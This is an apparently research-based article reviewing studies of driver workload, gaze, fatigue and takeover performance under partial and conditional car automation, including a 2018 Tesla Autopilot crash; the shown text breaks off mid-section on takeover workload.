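A road study suggests that the extra capacity may be smaller than it feels. In 2018, Solís-Marcos and colleagues asked 23 drivers of a Volvo S90 to do a visual task while driving and while supervising. According to Stapel and colleagues, the drivers looked at the task for longer when the automation was on, but they completed about as much of it and made more mistakes. In simulators, by contrast, the amount completed rose by 161%.

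The comparison between studies with and without a task is limited because only five studies had a task, and these may have differed from the others in ways that also affected the ratings. The difference between the two groups was only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.038). A better test would give the same drivers a task on some trips and none on others.

### Drivers look away more

In the meta-analysis, partial automation most clearly affected where drivers looked. Across 37 results from 17 groups, drivers looked more at things unrelated to driving and less at the road when the automation was on. The difference was medium-sized (0.513 in absolute value), and there was no evidence that missing studies had inflated it.

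Vasta and Biondi also separated the places where people looked:

| Change under partial automation | Size of difference |
|---|---|
| More looking at the instrument panel and displays | 0.655 |
| Less looking at the road ahead and mirrors | 0.620 |
| More looking elsewhere, or more widely | 0.395 |

Not all of this is neglect, since the instrument panel usually shows whether the automation is working and checking it can be part of supervising. The last row includes measures of how widely the eyes moved, and a driver who no longer has to steer may look around at traffic more. In a simulator study of 32 people by He and colleagues, those with automation spent more time looking at cues that helped them anticipate what other vehicles would do.

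Still, drivers did spend more time on other tasks, such as texting. The overall increase was small (0.281, with an interval from 0.050 to 0.513) and came mainly from the three groups tested in simulators. The evidence for it is also weaker, since small studies again tended to report the largest effects.

Vasta and Biondi suggest that supervising drivers become bored and look for something to do, which brings their workload back to a comfortable level. This would explain why drivers look away more while their workload stays about the same. A driver might put less effort into the road and more into her phone, and a measure of her total effort would not change.

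A simpler possibility is that people look away because the car no longer drifts when they do. When a driver is steering, the car starts to drift if they look away from the road for several seconds. Partial automation prevents this, so people may look away more whether or not they are bored. The pooled results can't separate these explanations, because many of the studies measured either workload or gaze but not both.

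### Sixteen drivers in a Tesla

The road studies in the meta-analysis reached very different conclusions. In eight of them, drivers rated their workload, effort or strain. Two found supervising harder than driving, two found it easier, and four found no overall difference.

Stapel and colleagues found two different answers within one experiment. In March 2017 they put 16 people in a Tesla Model S on Dutch motorways. Eight were Tesla owners, most of whom used the car's Autopilot system every day, and eight had never used driving automation. Everyone both drove manually and supervised Autopilot on a busy part of the Amsterdam ring road with many slip roads, and on a quiet, straight stretch of motorway where drivers mostly ended up behind a lorry.

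Each of the four drives lasted ten minutes. For the second half, drivers pressed a button whenever they heard a tone. After each drive they completed the NASA-TLX questionnaire.

| | Owners, driving | Owners, supervising | Newcomers, driving | Newcomers, supervising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated workload, busy road | 48% | 24% | 43% | 43% |
| Rated workload, quiet road | 32% | 10% | 30% | 25% |
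| Response time, busy road | 491 ms | 548 ms | 460 ms | 532 ms |
| Response time, quiet road | 386 ms | 379 ms | 420 ms | 451 ms |

Owners rated supervising about 23 points lower than driving, while newcomers rated the two about the same. But drivers as a whole responded to the tones 38 milliseconds more slowly when supervising. Stapel and colleagues cite a figure from the test's international standard that driving slows responses by 52 milliseconds compared with not driving. By that comparison, the extra load of supervising was modest but not trivial.

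Slow responses could also mean that the drivers were underloaded. Stapel and colleagues reject this because drivers reported being no sleepier under automation and their responses did not get slower over time. The slowdown was also larger on the busy road (64 milliseconds) than on the quiet one (13 milliseconds). Underload is most likely when little is happening, so it should have slowed responses more on the quiet road.

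The argument is persuasive, but only 14 drivers had usable response times, and the difference between the busy and quiet roads could have been due to chance (p = 0.065). Drivers can also be inattentive without being sleepy. Even so, underload is unlikely to explain the slow responses in a ten-minute drive through Amsterdam traffic with researchers in the car.

Stapel and colleagues suggest that the owners found supervising easy because they underestimated how much attention it took. If so, experienced drivers may overestimate how much attention they can safely give to other things.

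Loyalty to the car might explain part of it. The owners came from a Tesla forum, and Stapel and colleagues acknowledge that people who like their car may show it by giving the automation a low workload score. One of the eight owners was also the experiment's safety instructor, who had already watched eight other participants. Testing owners of several brands in both their own cars and cars they don't own would help separate experience from loyalty.

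### Seventy-one drivers in four cars

A University of Utah team tested many more drivers, the 71 newcomers to partial automation whose workload measures agreed so little with one another. *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands Between Manual and Partially Automated Driving* compared their heart rate, heart rate variability and response times in the two modes and found no significant difference in any of them.

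Average response times differed more between driving and supervising than the title suggests. The paper gives results for two age groups in each of the four cars, and drivers were slower when supervising in seven of these eight combinations. The average slowdown was about 14 milliseconds. This could be due to chance (p = 0.10), but it is in the same direction as the Dutch result and close to the slowdown on the quiet Dutch road. The comparison is only approximate because the Utah drivers responded to a vibration and the Dutch drivers to a tone.

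The paper also reports "extreme evidence" that automation had no effect, based on Bayes factors of 0.0004 or less. A Bayes factor compares how well two statistical models account for the data. Here, the model that included automation allowed its effect to differ by age group and by car, which added eight quantities to estimate. The data are strong evidence against that model, but much weaker evidence against a small slowdown that is the same for everyone.

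McDonnell, Simmons and colleagues (2023), in *This is your brain on autopilot*, compared brain activity in what appear to be the same drivers. They found no detectable change in theta, their sign of mental workload, or in alpha, their sign of visual engagement. Alpha rose when drivers closed their eyes before setting off, so the equipment could detect a large change.

An earlier report, apparently on the same drives, reached a slightly different conclusion. *Driver's Arousal and Workload Under Partial Vehicle Automation* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2020) found that drivers responded more slowly, missed more signals and had less alpha power when supervising. These differences were statistically significant, but each accounted for at most 2.7% of the variation in its measure. The report kept the two highways separate in its analysis, while the 2021 paper averaged them, which may be one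 reason a borderline result was significant only in the earlier report.

The two publications agree that any difference is small, but they don't independently confirm each other if they rely on the same drives. The same caution applies to the brain-activity paper.

Strayer and colleagues interpret the slower responses as a sign that people paid slightly more attention to the road when the car was steering. This is compatible with the Dutch view that supervising raises mental load, because careful watching uses mental capacity. It is unclear whether the car made the extra watching necessary or whether these drivers, who were new to the technology, were especially careful.

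The drivers had good reason to be careful, because the researchers trained them, asked them to keep their hands on the wheel and sat beside them on every drive. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2020), which commissioned the work, adds in its summary that drivers were not allowed to use their phones. More than 80% said afterwards that they would not feel comfortable using the automation without monitoring it closely. The experiment is good evidence of how much effort supervising takes when people do it properly, but it is not good evidence of how they behave when they are alone.

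In a follow-up by the same team, *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior Under Partial Vehicle Automation* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023), behavioural results again suggested that drivers paid more attention to the road when supervising, and brain recordings showed no drop in attention or workload. On an easier stretch of highway, though, drivers paid less attention to supervising after six to eight weeks of using the car.

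### Why the road studies disagree

Kim, Revell and colleagues (2023), in *Partially automated driving has higher workload than manual driving*, reached the opposite conclusion from the owners in the Dutch study. Eight people drove three cars on highways and urban roads, and on average they rated supervising as more work than driving. Workload ratings were also higher in town than on the highway, and higher among less experienced drivers.

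With eight drivers, one or two people who disliked the automation could change the average considerably, and Kim and colleagues advise caution. Their result is a useful counterexample to the idea that supervising always feels easier, but it can't show how often supervising feels harder.

The studies also differ in ways that could produce different answers even if all of them are right.

| Study | Drivers | Roads | Workload when supervising, compared with driving |
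|---|---|---|---|
| Stapel and colleagues | 8 owners, 8 newcomers | Busy and quiet motorways | Ratings lower for owners, unchanged for newcomers; slower responses overall |
| Utah team | 71 newcomers | Two interstate highways | No reliable change in heart or brain signals; responses perhaps slightly slower |
| Kim and colleagues | 8, with varying experience | Highways and urban roads | Higher ratings |

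The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. The Utah papers compare bodily signals and response times rather than NASA-TLX ratings, so they don't directly contradict a study in which people reported a higher or lower workload. The Dutch and Utah studies can be compared on heart rate, and neither found a difference. Their response times also tend in the same direction.

Experience is the most likely reason for the differences in ratings. Newcomers have to learn the controls and what the car can handle, which owners already know. In the Dutch study, owners also trusted the automation more. But in the 2018 Volvo study, neither experienced nor inexperienced drivers rated workload significantly differently between the two modes. Owners who use the automation every day may also be people who found it restful from the start, since those who found it tiring may have switched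 it off.

**The road** affects how often the driver has to step in. On a straight motorway, a supervising driver may go many minutes without correcting anything. In town, she has to judge whether the car has detected a cyclist or a parked van, and she has less time to act if it hasn't. This could explain why urban driving contributed to high ratings for automation, although a driver in town has more to do in either mode. The larger slowdown in busy Dutch traffic supports the idea, but the Utah team found no significant differences between an interstate with 175,000 vehicles a day and one with 19,000.

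**The quality of the automation** also matters, because a driver who expects mistakes has to watch more closely. In a 2016 road study, Banks and Stanton tested a prototype with drivers who had not been trained on it. Average workload ratings rose from 27% in manual driving to 42% with the automation. The drivers reported problems with how the car behaved, and they had to answer interview questions and supervise lane changes. Some of the added workload therefore came from the experiment and the system rather than from watching the road.

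Because of these differences, supervising could be easier than driving for a Tesla owner on a quiet motorway and harder for a newcomer with an unreliable car in town. No road study has varied all of them with enough drivers to show how much each one contributes. The evidence does show that automating steering and speed does not always leave the driver with much less mental work.

### What newer systems could change

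Most of these results describe cars from before 2020. The Dutch drivers used Autopilot software from around 2017, and the Utah cars were 2018 and 2019 models. Vasta and Biondi included studies up to May 2024, so their average may not apply to systems that start lane changes themselves or steer through city streets.

A more capable car should need fewer corrections, which should make supervising it less tiring from moment to moment, but the driver also gets fewer chances to learn what its mistakes look like. Hands-free driving removes only the light physical work of holding the wheel.

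Automatic lane changes could affect driver workload more than hands-free steering. In the Dutch experiment, drivers responded to the tones about 250 milliseconds more slowly during lane changes, more than six times the average slowdown from supervising. Stapel and colleagues left lane changes out of their main comparison of the two modes, so their result applies to little more than staying in lane.

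Lane changes are demanding partly because the driver has to check the mirrors, judge the speed of other cars and decide whether to go. She could save a good deal of effort if the car times the lane change and she only has to glance at the mirror. She saves much less if she still makes every check herself, and she may have to hurry because she did not choose when to start.

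## What happens to a supervising driver over hours and weeks?

Most experiments on supervising partial automation last less than an hour, and most participants have never used it before. Owners supervise the same car day after day, often on the same road. Their workload might fall because they have learned when the car needs watching, or because they have largely stopped watching it. A low workload rating fits both explanations, although they have opposite consequences for safety.

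### Why might watching be hard?

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that engineers automated tasks in factories and aircraft because they considered people unreliable, then relied on a person to notice when the automation failed and take over. Bainbridge thought people were badly suited to this because even someone highly motivated cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens, and operators who rarely do a task by hand lose the skill to do it in an emergency.

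Applied to cars, her argument implies that improving partial automation can make supervision worse. A driver gets regular practice at catching mistakes if the car makes one every ten kilometres, but almost none if it makes one every 10,000 kilometres.

Bainbridge took her half-hour limit from research on vigilance, the ability to keep detecting rare events. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth, who was studying why radar operators missed signals, had people watch a pointer move around a dial and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. This decline, called the *vigilance decrement*, can set in sooner. Heikoop, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Acclimatizing to automation*, cite a 1974 review in which at least half of the eventual loss came within 15 minutes.

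Researchers disagree about the cause. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued in 2008 that watching is hard and stressful mental work, and that detection falls because people use up mental resources faster than they recover them. *When Context Dominates* (2026) applies a similar idea to driving and suggests that people who have to stay alert for rare dangers may remain tense even when they have nothing else to do.

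Young and Stanton proposed almost the reverse in 2002. In their theory of *malleable attentional resources*, a person's capacity shrinks when a task demands little. Suppose a driver has 100 units of attention and driving takes 50 of them, so her workload is 50%. Supervising takes only 20. If her capacity stays at 100, her workload drops to 20% and she has 80 units to spare. If her capacity shrinks to 50, her workload is 40% and she has only 30 to spare, compared with 50 while driving. An emergency that demands 70 units in total would then exceed her capacity, although she could have handled it while driving.

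The evidence came from simulator drives in which drivers also did a task on a display. With more automation, they got fewer answers right per second they spent looking at the display. That could mean they had less capacity, but a driver who is in no hurry may also look at the display longer than necessary.

*Passive fatigue* develops more slowly. Desmond and Hancock used the term in 2000 for tiredness that comes from having too little to do for a long time, which they distinguished from the tiredness of a demanding drive. A fully rested driver can develop it on an empty motorway.

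Drivers may also act to relieve their boredom. According to self-regulation theories, people try to keep demand at a comfortable level, so they slow down when they have too much to deal with and reach for the phone or the radio when they have too little. Vasta and Biondi's suggestion about bored drivers is a theory of this kind. If they are right, the main danger is that supervising drivers will turn to other activities out of boredom.

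| Explanation | How supervising should feel | What should change with time | Effect of a moderate extra task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching is effortful | Demanding and stressful | Detection falls as resources run down | Makes watching worse |
| Capacity shrinks | Easy | Capacity falls soon after demand does | Restores capacity |
| Passive fatigue | Easy at first, then tiring | Sleepiness builds up gradually | Keeps the driver alert |
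| Drivers seek stimulation | Dull until they find something to do | Other activities increase, and alertness comes and goes | Relieves boredom, but may take the driver's eyes off the road |

All four explanations could be partly right, since a driver may start by watching hard, grow tired and then pick up a phone. Their predictions conflict most clearly about how an extra task affects the driver. To test them, researchers could give some supervising drivers a spoken quiz and leave others in silence, then make the automation fail after either five minutes or fifty. If the quiz slowed reactions at both times, watching probably takes effort that the quiz competes for. If the quiz helped as early as five minutes, before drivers had time to tire, shrinking capacity would be the likelier explanation. Passive fatigue predicts that the quiz would help mainly after fifty minutes. Letting another group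 choose their own activities would show whether drivers manage their own alertness well.

### Sleepier, but still spotting hazards

Each existing experiment tests part of this question. For *Mind the road*, 28 people each spent two separate hours in a simulator, on a dark road with no scenery. In one drive, they steered by hand against gusts of wind while the simulator held their speed at 80 km/h. In the other, the automation handled both speed and steering. During both drives, they pressed a button whenever they saw a parked car sticking out into their lane.

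Drivers rated supervising as less work than manual driving, with an average NASA-TLX score of 7.0 out of 20 compared with 8.2. But their eyes were closed more of the time when supervising. The share rose from about 5% in the first ten minutes to 11% in the last ten, compared with a rise from about 2% to 3% in manual driving. Drivers said they were sleepier after both drives than before, with no reliable difference between the two.

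Despite this, drivers responded correctly to about 99% of the parked cars in both conditions. Supervising drivers reacted slightly faster than manual drivers for the first 20 minutes, but not after that. The differences at any one time could have been due to chance, but reaction times changed differently in the two conditions over the hour (p = 0.047). This fits passive fatigue better than a rapid loss of capacity, because the supervising drivers seem to have had attention to spare at first.

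The high detection rate is less reassuring than it looks because a badly parked car appeared roughly a hundred times an hour and stayed visible for 3.5 seconds, giving drivers frequent practice and plenty of time. *Mind the road* summarises a similar 40-minute task that Greenlee and colleagues ran in 2022. People detected fewer hazards over time whether they were driving or supervising, but only those supervising got worse at telling dangerous cars from harmless ones. Automation failures on a real motorway are far rarer than in either experiment.

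People also grew tired when driving manually. In the *Mind the road* experiment, drivers' average deviation from the middle of the lane grew from 0.53 to 0.62 metres over the hour. Partial automation would prevent that drift, so a tired supervising driver may be safer than a tired manual one until the car makes a mistake.

### How much of the work is watching?

A test-track experiment comes close to separating the effort of watching from the effort of steering. In *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving*, Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023) had 23 people each take three 17-minute rides in a prototype Volkswagen Golf around a two-kilometre loop in Stuttgart. In one ride they drove by hand. In another the car drove and they had to watch constantly in case it failed. In the third the car also drove, but the researchers told them it would warn them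 in advance if they needed to take over.

Drivers rated their workload about 3 points lower when constantly watching the automated car than when driving, a difference that could easily be chance. They rated it another 11 points lower when told the car would warn them. The car steered and controlled its speed in both automated rides, but most of the reduction came when drivers no longer had to watch. This is some of the best evidence that watching takes effort.

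On the same ride, people also rated their sleepiness 0.8 points higher on a nine-point scale than in manual driving, and their brain recordings showed more alpha power, which the researchers interpret as drowsiness. So having to watch may tire people and still help keep them awake. The ride was slow and deliberately monotonous, on a closed track, and none of the participants had used automated vehicles before. The gap between watching and not watching could be larger in traffic.

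### What happens when drivers have nothing else to do?

In *The effect of prolonged conditionally automated driving on fatigue*, Coyne, Khan and colleagues (2026) had people complete a 50-minute simulator drive under conditional automation with no other task. Eighty percent showed signs of sleepiness, and almost half had to make an effort to stay awake. They reported more fatigue than during manual driving or an automated drive in which they did a memory test.

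The memory test helped these drivers, which supports passive fatigue or shrinking capacity as an explanation. But they had no duty to watch the road, so the experiment cannot show whether the same test would distract a driver who does. An extra task might keep a supervising driver awake but still make her miss a stopped lorry.

Coyne and colleagues regard the fatigue as a failure of self-regulation, meaning that drivers did not manage to keep themselves alert. Coyne (2025), in *Merging psychology and technology*, a doctoral thesis from the same project, adds that bodily signs of fatigue peaked repeatedly, with brief recoveries in between. Fatigue caused only by a steady draining of resources should build up without such breaks. The recoveries suggest that drivers noticed they were drifting off and roused themselves, although heart rate and blinking also vary for other reasons.

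Short studies can miss fatigue. In *Effect of prolonged periods of conditionally automated driving* (2019), a simulator study, fatigue appeared mainly after 20 to 40 minutes, with large differences between people. The Dutch Tesla experiment found no increase in sleepiness, but its ten-minute drives ended before most people would have become tired. It could still show that watching takes effort at the start of a trip.

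### Nine test drivers who got used to the car

Workload can also fall over time for a harmless reason. In March 2016 Heikoop and colleagues had nine employees of a large car company supervise a Tesla Model S on British motorways for two drives of about 32 minutes each. All had advanced driver training, but none had used Autopilot. They followed a lead car, with a safety driver beside them.

Average workload on the NASA-TLX fell from 21% in the first drive to 16% in the second. Heart rate fell from 71 to 66 beats a minute, dropping in eight of the nine drivers. Heikoop and colleagues attribute this to drivers getting used to the car. The drivers' stress questionnaires fit that explanation, because distress fell and engagement rose, whereas passive fatigue should have reduced engagement.

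But the drivers stopped between the two drives to fill in questionnaires, which may have refreshed them. The second drive may also have been easier, since they had to override the automation only four times, compared with nine in the first. Heart rate tends to fall over time in manual driving too, and without a manual drive for comparison, the study can't show how much of the change was due to automation. The researchers didn't test for statistical significance because they considered nine people too few.

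In one of the two drives, participants also had to press a button whenever they passed under a bridge. They responded to 88% of the bridges, and their average workload rating was 19% with the task and 18% without it. This suggests that these drivers had some spare attention, although bridges are easy to see and missing one had no consequences.

### Can brain recordings show which explanation is right?

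Researchers disagree about what the brain's rhythms mean, and recordings of tired drivers have not resolved the disagreement. In the *Mind the road* experiment, alpha, beta (a faster rhythm) and theta power all rose over the hour, whether people were driving or supervising. Coyne and colleagues also found fatigue, but beta fell as a share of total power.

Research on train drivers gives further reason for caution. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) compared an earlier and a later drive, both in a simulator and on real trains. The researchers expected all three brain rhythms to strengthen with fatigue, but none clearly did. On real trains, theta fell from 6.8 to 5.4, although heart rate variability rose, as expected in people who are less aroused.

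Part of the problem may be that a given brain signal means something different when a person is not steering. In *Understanding Mental States in Active and Autonomous Driving with EEG* (Angkan, Hungler and Etemad, 2025), 31 people did identical tasks in active and autonomous driving at three levels of difficulty. Brain activity followed similar trends across the levels in both modes but was lower overall in autonomous driving. Computer models trained to recognise mental states in one mode did poorly in the other.

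Angkan and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to movement and attention. Lower activity could therefore come partly from resting hands and feet, and does not necessarily mean that the driver has stopped thinking about the road. Because of this difference, a system trained to detect tiredness in people who are steering may misjudge people who are supervising.

### Thirty commuters over six to eight weeks

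An hour in a simulator cannot show what happens once the novelty has worn off. The most informative study of this is *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, by Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023). The University of Utah team lent partly automated cars to 30 people who had never used such a system. Each person commuted at least 40 minutes a day on interstate highways and used the car for that commute for six to eight weeks.

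Before and after this period, they drove two interstates around Salt Lake City with a researcher in the car, both by hand and with the automation on. These are their average response times on the detection response task, in milliseconds:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Straight interstate, driving | 431 | 419 |
| Straight interstate, supervising | 476 | 439 |
| **Extra time when supervising** | **45** | **20** |
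| Mountain interstate, driving | 435 | 434 |
| Mountain interstate, supervising | 483 | 479 |
| **Extra time when supervising** | **48** | **45** |

At first, supervising slowed people's responses by about the same amount on the straight road and the winding one. After several weeks, the slowdown had more than halved on the straight road but hardly changed on the winding one. Strayer and colleagues therefore think that drivers gave less attention to supervising on the straight road, which was easier.

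An equally good explanation is that drivers had become better at supervising. A driver who knows that the car handles a straight road well can check it less often and still notice a problem. The detection response task cannot distinguish efficient from careless supervision. The result is evidence against a growing loss of capacity, which should have made drivers respond more slowly and miss more signals. On the straight road, they caught 97% of the signals while supervising, up from 95%.

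The statistical tests make this change look more certain than it is. They used tens of thousands of button presses from only 30 people. The analysis accounted for differences in people's overall speed, but not for differences in how much automation or practice affected each person. Brain recordings from the same drives showed no reliable effect of the weeks of practice.

### Driving by choice or by instruction

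Cameras recorded the commutes, with no researcher in the car. Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023) analysed 297 hours of this video in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*. They asked participants to use the automation on the interstate as often as they felt comfortable, and participants had it on more than 70% of the time. On one randomly chosen day each week, the researchers told them not to use it.

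This gave two kinds of manual driving to compare with automation, and the answer depended on which one the researchers used.

| Behaviour with automation on | Compared with driving manually by choice | Compared with days of driving manually on instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Visible signs of fatigue | More | No reliable difference |
| Texting | More | No reliable difference |
| Listening to the radio | More | More |
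| Fidgeting | More | Perhaps less (p = 0.06) |

Drivers tended to switch the automation off in difficult conditions, most often slow traffic, so the driving they chose to do by hand included more of the difficult stretches, where they had good reason not to use the phone. On the manual-only days they also drove the easy stretches by hand, and they texted about as much as they did with automation. A study that looks only at when drivers choose to use automation could easily attribute texting to the automation when it depends on the traffic.

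Even the better comparison is slightly biased against automation, because it compares automated driving on mostly easy stretches with whole manual commutes. This bias should have made texting look more common with automation, so the lack of a reliable difference is somewhat reassuring, although a study of 30 drivers could have missed a modest effect. Comparing all driving on days when automation was available with all driving on manual-only days would remove the bias.

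Texting became more common over the weeks, but by a similar amount whether or not the automation was on. Cooper and colleagues note that drivers texted little in the first week and much more afterwards, and that this jump alone might explain the trend. Perhaps drivers held back from texting until they forgot about the camera. If so, studies that last only a few days may underestimate how often drivers use their phones.

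The cars also gave drivers more warnings as the weeks went on, which the researchers take as a sign of more relaxed supervision. But 29 of the 30 drivers' cars warned them when they put too little force on the steering wheel. Only the other driver's car, a Cadillac, checked where the driver was looking. The increase is therefore good evidence that drivers held the wheel less firmly, but weak evidence that they watched the road less. Some drivers got several warnings a minute and treated them as a nuisance to silence with a light push on the wheel.

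Participants' survey answers differ from the camera recordings. They reported doing more unrelated things with the automation on and becoming more comfortable letting their minds wander. They also said that they kept monitoring the car and chose carefully when to use the automation. Cameras cannot record mind-wandering, so daydreaming may be the main way these drivers relieved their boredom. A daydreaming driver keeps her eyes on the road but may take longer to notice the car making a mistake.

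### Do drivers look away more as they gain experience?

Other studies in everyday traffic are less reassuring. In 2019, Dunn and colleagues at Virginia Tech analysed two sets of recordings, one of people driving their own cars and one of people who had borrowed cars for a few weeks. The owners were more likely to do other things when the automation was on, but the borrowers did not show the same increase. Strayer and colleagues cite an increase of up to 50% from this work.

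Dunn and colleagues suggested that drivers are cautious while they learn what the system can do, then start doing other things once they trust it. The idea is plausible, but owners differ from borrowers in more than experience. People who buy a car with partial automation may already have wanted to do other things at the wheel, and people in a borrowed car may take more care.

Following the same drivers over time avoids this problem. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) tracked 20 people in Massachusetts, half of them in a Volvo that could steer itself. After a month, the Volvo drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement while using the automation, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel.

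That conflicts with the Utah result, where phone use rose by a similar amount with and without automation. The Massachusetts figure comes from only ten drivers and counts taking hands off the wheel, which drivers can do while still watching the road. But the Utah drivers had much more training than most owners get and had agreed to obey the law and not carry passengers, so their behaviour may be close to the best one can expect from ordinary commuters.

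Studies of where drivers look also have mixed results. Strayer and colleagues describe recordings by Fridman and colleagues in which drivers using partial automation continued to monitor the road safely, and others by Gaspar and Carney in which they looked away for longer at a time. Both can be true if drivers save long glances away from the road for quiet stretches. Fridman and colleagues call this *functional vigilance*, which means watching as closely as the driver thinks the situation requires. It works as long as drivers can tell in advance when they will need to intervene.

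### A fatal crash in Mountain View

On March 23, 2018, a 38-year-old man was driving to work in a Tesla Model X on a freeway in Mountain View, California, with Autopilot on. The car steered into the paved area between the freeway and a left exit lane, sped up and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 miles per hour (114 km/h). He died of his injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates major transport accidents, published its findings in 2020 as *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation and a Crash Attenuator*.

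Autopilot had been on for almost 19 minutes. The car began to move left about six seconds before the crash and detected no hands on the steering wheel from then on. The driver, who had a game active on his phone, did not brake or steer away. The Board concluded that the car steered into the barrier because of Autopilot's limitations, and that the driver did not respond because he was distracted, probably by the game, and relied too much on Autopilot. It also blamed Tesla's method of checking that drivers were paying attention, which it found ineffective.

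He had told his family that the car had veered towards the same barrier before, and he must have corrected it in time on those trips. The case shows that a driver can know exactly where the automation fails, have caught the mistake before, and still miss it. This is a serious problem for functional vigilance, which depends on drivers using such knowledge at the right moment.

The crash is weaker evidence about why he was not watching. The Board's explanation is more consistent with a driver seeking stimulation than with one worn out by watching, but the phone's records did not show whether he was holding it or looking at it in the final seconds. One crash also cannot show how often supervision fails, because investigators do not examine the trips on which drivers successfully correct the car. People also crash while using phones in cars they are steering themselves. To find out whether partial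 automation makes such crashes more or less common, researchers would need to compare crash rates for similar drivers on the same roads, with the automation on and off.

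## What happens to workload when the car hands control back?

Conditional automation lets the driver stop watching the road, but she may have to take over all of the driving within a few seconds, when she has been thinking about something else.

The *time budget* for a takeover is the notice the car gives the driver, which researchers usually count as the seconds left before the car reaches the hazard. The *takeover time* is how long the driver takes to respond. *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* gave drivers a budget of 5 seconds and measured takeover time until they pressed a "takeover" button. Other researchers measure it until the first clear movement of the steering wheel or pedals. By either measure, a driver can have a short takeover time without having understood the traffic.

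### Six steps in a few seconds

On a motorway trip with roadworks halfway along, the driver is reading a message when the car signals that it can't handle the lane closure.

| Step | What she has to do | What it mainly uses |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Hear the signal and grasp that she must drive | Hearing, attention |
| Looking up | Drop the message and turn to the road | Control of attention, vision |
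| Rebuilding the picture | Find the cones, the nearby vehicles and her own speed | Vision, spatial reasoning, working memory |
| Deciding | Choose between braking and changing lanes | Judgement, working memory |
| Acting | Get her hands and feet back on the controls and use them | Movement, hand–eye coordination |
| Steadying the car | Correct its speed and position until it runs smoothly | Vision and movement together |

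Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind while using it. A driver taking back control can't look at her mirror and the traffic cones ahead at once, so she has to remember the van behind her while she judges the distance to the cones. In the study *Highly automated driving*, working memory best predicted collisions during takeovers, followed by hand–eye coordination and driving experience.

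When the car hands control back, workload rises because the driver has to do in a short time what a manual driver would have spread over the preceding minutes. Someone who has been steering already knows that there is a van in the next lane and only has to check that it is still there. The steps also overlap. If there is little time, the driver may start to brake before checking the mirror, and then has to check it, choose a lane and hold the car steady at the same time.

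*Evaluating Effects of Cognitive Load, Takeover Request Lead Time, and Traffic Density* (Du, Kim and colleagues, 2020) timed two of these steps in a University of Michigan simulator. Across 640 takeovers, the 80 student drivers looked at the road about 1.1 seconds after the request and began to steer or brake about 2.3 seconds after it, which left them a little over a second to look and decide.

### What three more seconds are worth

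Du and colleagues gave drivers a time budget of 4 seconds in half of the takeovers and 7 seconds in the other half. Here is what those budgets would mean at 120 km/h (33 metres a second) for a driver who reacts as quickly as their average participant:

| | 4-second budget | 7-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the hazard at the request | 133 m | 233 m |
| Distance covered before she looks up | 37 m | 37 m |
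| Distance covered before she acts | 77 m | 77 m |
| Distance left when she acts | 57 m | 157 m |
| Time left at the same speed | 1.7 s | 4.7 s |
| Braking needed to stop in time | 9.8 m/s² | 3.5 m/s² |

The last row comes from the formula for stopping at a constant rate:

braking needed = speed² ÷ (2 × distance left)

An ordinary car on dry asphalt can brake at about 9.8 m/s² at most, while 3.5 m/s² is firm but unremarkable braking. The longer time budget gives the driver 75% more notice but nearly triples the time she has left after her first reaction. With the shorter budget, she probably has to swerve, and she has less than two seconds to check whether the next lane is free.

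In the experiment itself, where speeds were much lower, drivers began to act at about the same time under both budgets. Du and colleagues suggest this was because every scene looked urgent. With 4 seconds' notice, drivers braked or steered harder and came closer to a collision. In the scenes that required a lane change, their smallest time to collision averaged about 1.3 seconds, compared with 3.0 seconds with the longer budget. This measure excludes actual collisions, so it may understate the danger of short notice.

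*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review, found that drivers generally take longer to resume control when they are given more time to do so. A slower response can be a good sign, because a driver with time to spare can look properly before acting.

Giving drivers more time to take over may reduce the risk without reducing the effort. In *Analyzing the Influencing Factors and Workload Variation of Takeover Behavior*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested 37 drivers in a simulator in Wuhan, comparing takeover times of 3 and 7 seconds. Total workload ratings did not differ significantly, and drivers' pupils were wider when they had 7 seconds. The researchers think drivers used the extra time to study the road.

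### How steeply does workload rise?

The University of Leeds ran one of the few experiments to follow workload moment by moment through a takeover. *Physiological indicators of driver workload during car-following scenarios and takeovers* (Radhakrishnan, Merat and colleagues, 2022) reports the heart, breathing and skin measurements. *Using pupillometry and gaze-based metrics for understanding drivers' mental workload* (Radhakrishnan, Louw and colleagues, 2023) reports pupil size and gaze. Both papers include ratings from the same drives, so they don't independently confirm each other.

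The researchers recruited 32 people and analysed data from 26. Thirteen supervised the car, and the other 13 did a puzzle on a touchscreen while it drove. On a simulated urban road at 40 miles per hour (64 km/h), the car followed another vehicle 0.5 or 1.5 seconds behind (about 9 or 27 metres). After several minutes, it asked the driver to take over because the lane markings had faded. In half of the takeovers, the vehicle ahead had turned off about five seconds earlier.

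While the car was driving, the supervising drivers' heart rate, heart rate variability, breathing, skin conductance, pupil size and ratings didn't differ reliably between headways of 9 and 27 metres. On average, their pupils were about as wide as when they followed a vehicle manually, but pupil size fluctuated much more. This fluctuation doesn't necessarily reflect changes in mental effort, because the drivers looked around more and pupils change size as the eyes refocus between near and far objects.

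The supervising drivers' pupils were wider between the takeover request and their response than in the 10 seconds before the request, and they were still wide in the 10 seconds after the response. With stable differences between drivers set aside, the stage of the takeover accounted for 69% of the variation in pupil size in the drives with the short headway and 39% in those with the long one. These are large effects, measured in 13 drivers.

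A vehicle close ahead seems to have added to the workload, though the evidence for this is weaker. These comparisons pool both groups of drivers and cover the time from the request until 10 seconds after the driver took control:

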